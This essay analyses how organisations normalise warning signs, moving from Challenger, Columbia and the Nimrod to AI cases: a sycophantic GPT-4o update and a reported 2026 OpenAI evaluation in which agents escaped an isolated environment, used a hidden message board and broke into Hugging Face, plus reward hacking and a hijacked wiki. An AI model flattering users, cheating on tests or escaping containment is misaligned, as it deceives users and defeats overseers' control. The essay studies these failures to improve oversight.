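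The forecast for that launch was unusually cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. On the evening before the launch, they recommended against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. The discussion focused largely on two flights on which gas had leaked past the rings, one at 53°F and the other at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain much about the leaks. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. In Geraghty's account, a firm limit had become the remark that "lower temperatures are in the direction of badness".

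Looking at more of the record would have helped. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights, and on seven of those flights the O-rings in the joints between segments were damaged. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster, printed a plot of those seven flights alone. The coldest flight had the most damage, but the warmest had the second most, so the plot shows no clear trend. The commission then added the flights without damage.

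| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

All 16 undamaged flights took place at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be

(7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) × (4/20) ≈ 0.4%.

This slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the data, but the pattern is still strong. A flight without damage looks uninformative on its own, but an analyst who leaves out all such flights can't see that damage was rare in warm weather and occurred on every flight in cold weather.

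Three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, reanalysed the record in 1989 with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes. Applied to the 23 flights, the simplest version of the method gives

P(damage) = 1 / (1 + e^−(15.04 − 0.232T)),

where T is the temperature in Fahrenheit. The chance of some damage is about 23% at 70°F and over 99% at 31°F, the temperature forecast for the launch. Damage did not usually lead to disaster, so the statisticians also estimated how often damage would progress to the loss of a joint. They put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 31°F at 13% or more, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

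The 13% is uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The statistician Michael Lavine pointed out in 1991 that different curves fit the 23 flights about equally well but give very different estimates at 31°F. This uncertainty hardly weakens the case for waiting, since nobody had evidence that the seals would work at that temperature.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, attacked the reasoning behind the earlier launches in an appendix to its report. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius, and NASA had described this as a safety factor of three because failure would have taken three times as much erosion. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beams crack a third of the way through under a normal load. Nobody designed the beams to crack, so the crack is evidence that the engineers do not understand the bridge, and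 there is no safety factor.

Feynman also rejected the argument from past success, remarking that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next. For 24 flights without a disaster, the calculation used earlier for the 60 clean runs gives an upper limit of about 12% on the failure rate. The record was therefore compatible with losing one shuttle in nine flights, whereas NASA managers told Feynman the figure was one in 100,000.

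### Columbia and Nimrod

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam, but it had done so on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable photographs. The damage had always been repairable. The accident board found in 2003 that NASA had gradually stopped treating foam as a threat to the vehicle and come to see the damage as a routine maintenance issue between flights. Two missions before the accident, a large piece had hit a booster, and NASA kept flying without first resolving the problem.

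Engineers who saw film of foam striking the space shuttle Columbia asked for photographs of the wing in orbit. Managers declined, partly because foam had never brought down a shuttle. According to the accident investigation board, the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe before managers would get the images, but they needed the images to prove it.

In Britain, the same complacency affected a safety case. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft that had been flying for over 30 years, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe, a hazard that had been in the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently written a safety case that should have identified and dealt with this hazard.

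Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for so long. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer when it handed the work over. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the case without reading the reports properly.

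The people who wrote this safety case never seriously looked for warnings, so they had none to argue away. That many open hazards would have left the top claim unsupported under the strict rules of Assurance 2.0, but only if somebody had recorded them. An AI developer whose last five models caused no disaster could easily begin its next safety case with the same assumption that the system is safe.

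### Criticisms of Vaughan's account

Vaughan's 1996 book on Challenger found that nobody broke the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk, according to Psych Safety's summary. The book rejected the usual explanation at the time, that NASA managers under schedule pressure had knowingly overridden the engineers.

The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that this explanation substitutes culture for power. Events on the evening before the Challenger launch give his objection some support. Thiokol's engineers argued against launching for hours, which they would have had no reason to do if they had normalised the risk. They did not change their minds, but the recommendation changed after a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

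Vaughan acknowledges that there was pressure, and told Times Higher Education that outside pressures "trickle down through the organisation in very subtle and insidious ways", affecting what seems reasonable long before anyone gives an order. This explains the years of accepted erosion better than the last evening. The two accounts are compatible if the accepted erosion left engineers with no clear standard to appeal to, and managers then used their authority to settle the matter. However, the accounts suggest different remedies. The remedy for a drifting standard is to compare it with the original, and the remedy for pressure from above is to take the decision away from whoever is responsible for the schedule.

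Hindsight is a more general problem, because an investigator who works backwards from a disaster will almost always find a warning that somebody tolerated. NASA also tolerated many anomalies that never destroyed a shuttle, and those get much less attention. Vaughan responds by relying on documents written at the time and asking what the evidence looked like to the people who had it. Columbia seems to confirm the theory, but the accident board chose the comparison with Challenger after the second disaster, and Vaughan helped write that chapter of its report.

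Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide the outcome. In a 2008 study by Dillon and Tinsley, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, and only the ending differed. Participants who read that the mission had narrowly escaped failure through luck rated the manager about as highly as those who read of a plain success, and much more highly than those who read of a failure. This supports the third step in Vaughan's process, in which people treat a lucky escape as evidence of safety, but it does not show that organisations drift for years.

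### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company discounted some testers' doubts about a new model. Its standard tests generally looked good, and people seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and had to choose between positive figures and a few people's impressions. It chose the figures, a decision it now calls "the wrong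 call".

The figures were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also used such ratings to judge A/B tests. A model that had learned to please people would do well on that measure whether or not it was good for them. The training and the test both relied on the assumption that users approve of what is good for them. The testers' impressions did not depend on that assumption, so they were more valuable than their vagueness suggested.

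Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting its test results over its expert testers. That is a fair reading, but it is easier to reach in hindsight. None of the testers had explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Their remark that the model felt slightly off would be weak evidence if they said the same about most new models, and OpenAI does not report how often they had said it about earlier updates. Without those figures, the case shows that OpenAI discounted an anomaly once, but not that it had gradually become used to doing so.

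OpenAI promised to block future releases because of qualitative signals even when measures such as A/B tests look good. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as possible reasons to stop a release.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented case from 2026 comes closer to Vaughan's pattern. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline of what its staff had noticed beforehand.

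| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July outage did not know of the message board or its importance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
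| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service | They rebuilt the service, blocked the known routes and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert led staff to the agents' activity | They began stopping the evaluation, and the next day linked it to the Hugging Face break-in of 11–13 July |

The July repair resembles NASA's repairs to the O-ring joints. Staff found a fault, fixed it and resumed work, but within a day the agents had reached the internet by another route. Closing one route was useful but did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for routes. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

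This shows that people at OpenAI saw several warnings and that the evaluations continued, but not that accepting one warning made the next seem normal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a different failure, in which the people who saw the first signs and the leaders who handled the outage did not have the same information. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, likewise thinks that the humans remained largely unaware of the scale of what was happening. People cannot come to tolerate something they have never heard of. The on-call staff in June knew more, since they had identified the message board, but OpenAI has not published their reasoning.

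The account also relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements. Redwood Research, which investigated the models' behaviour with METR, says that confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the scope of its work.

Other evidence suggests pressure from executives. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two employees told executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

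Marcus (2026) concludes in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that a greedy company made a bad choice. In the emails, executives gave the schedule as their reason, but the emails do not show what the executives believed about the danger or whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have caught the agents. If the report is accurate, though, this part of the story fits Perrow's view better than Vaughan's.

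Staff may also have come to see cheating by models as normal. OpenAI calls reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, a common problem in training and testing. According to Fortune (2026), METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently assess its abilities. People who expect models to cheat can see an agent that breaks out of its test environment to find the answers as just another example. This is only a guess about how the staff saw the break-in, and interviews could test it.

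### Criteria set in advance and counts of exceptions

Writing down beforehand what would change the conclusion is only a partial remedy, as NASA's history shows. The design requirements for the O-rings and the foam, and the launch constraint, were criteria of this kind, but the people they were meant to restrain could waive them.

AI companies have the same difficulty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as one of those common elements. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July 2026 outside reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold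 that it set when it knew less. But if it does so as its models approach the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or let its standards slip.

Medicine provides some evidence that setting criteria in advance works when researchers cannot quietly change them. In 2015 Kaplan and Irvin studied large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Around 2000, researchers began to register their main outcome publicly before starting, and only two of the 25 later trials reported a benefit. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result suggests that many treatments had looked better than they were because researchers could choose a measure afterwards. An AI developer could do the equivalent by depositing dated criteria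 with an outsider before testing begins.

Another remedy is to count exceptions, so that people see the total as well as the latest case. In the example with the two safeguards, the developer would compare each month with the original standard of zero, and after a fixed number of exceptions somebody would have to justify the release again from scratch. Outsiders can keep such a count only if companies disclose their incidents. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose an earlier incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it.

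Counting exceptions does no good if nobody acts on the count. The Columbia board found that NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and had left over a third of them unreviewed for ten years. How people describe each exception seems to matter too. In experiments published in 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that had not happened, and fewer if they saw it as one that had almost happened. A developer could apply this with little effort by requiring every entry to state what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed. The experiments measured individuals' choices, and it is unclear how long the effect would last in an organisation that handles such entries every week.

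### Independent vetoes and the burden of proof

Outside review gives a developer better criticism, but if reviewers can only advise, the developer may overrule them to stay on schedule. The best evidence for giving reviewers the power to stop a project comes from the US Navy. It lost 16 submarines to accidents between 1915 and 1963, the last of them the Thresher, with 129 people aboard. It then set up a programme called SUBSAFE, in which engineers and safety staff who do not answer to the project manager must certify that a submarine can keep water out and recover from flooding. No submarine certified under the programme has sunk. The one submarine the Navy has lost since, the Scorpion in 1968, had not been fully certified.

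Submarines improved in many ways after 1963, so the programme can't be the only reason they became safer. Its task is also much easier than making frontier AI safe, because it covers a narrow and well-understood danger. The Nimrod inquiry also shows that a formally independent review achieves little if the reviewer does not read the material.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. Internal checks sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. That decision is better evidence that these checks work than a written promise, but it came just after a public scandal, when releasing a flawed model would have harmed the company more than usual.

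Insiders also have to feel able to object. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three dismissed employees believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, staff who believe the allegation may keep future doubts to themselves. This is a good reason to give the power to stop a release to someone the company cannot dismiss.

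The remaining remedy is to require proof of safety instead of proof of danger. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, criticised the company in 2025 for implying that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The Columbia engineers faced the same burden of proof when they asked for photographs.

With thalidomide, the burden of proof lay the other way. A company applied to sell the drug in the United States in 1960, when it was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. After a letter in a British medical journal linked the drug to nerve damage, she asked the company to show that it was safe in pregnancy, which the company could not do. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide,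 but in fewer than 20 in the United States. Kelsey did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous, and she had the authority to keep refusing approval. People remember the case because the refusal was right, but the same rule also delays good drugs.

OpenAI adopted a small version of this rule after the Hugging Face break-in. When a severe alert reaches the safety, security and research teams, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff traced the alert of 27 June to real activity by the agents, so the rule should have led to a pause. OpenAI calculates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But it improved the monitoring after learning of this incident, so the calculation is weak evidence of how well it would detect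 the next one.

The rule could decay in the way Vaughan described. If most alerts turn out to be harmless, tired staff will get used to declaring them false, and each quick dismissal that causes no trouble will make the next one easier. OpenAI could check for this by having someone outside those teams re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts.
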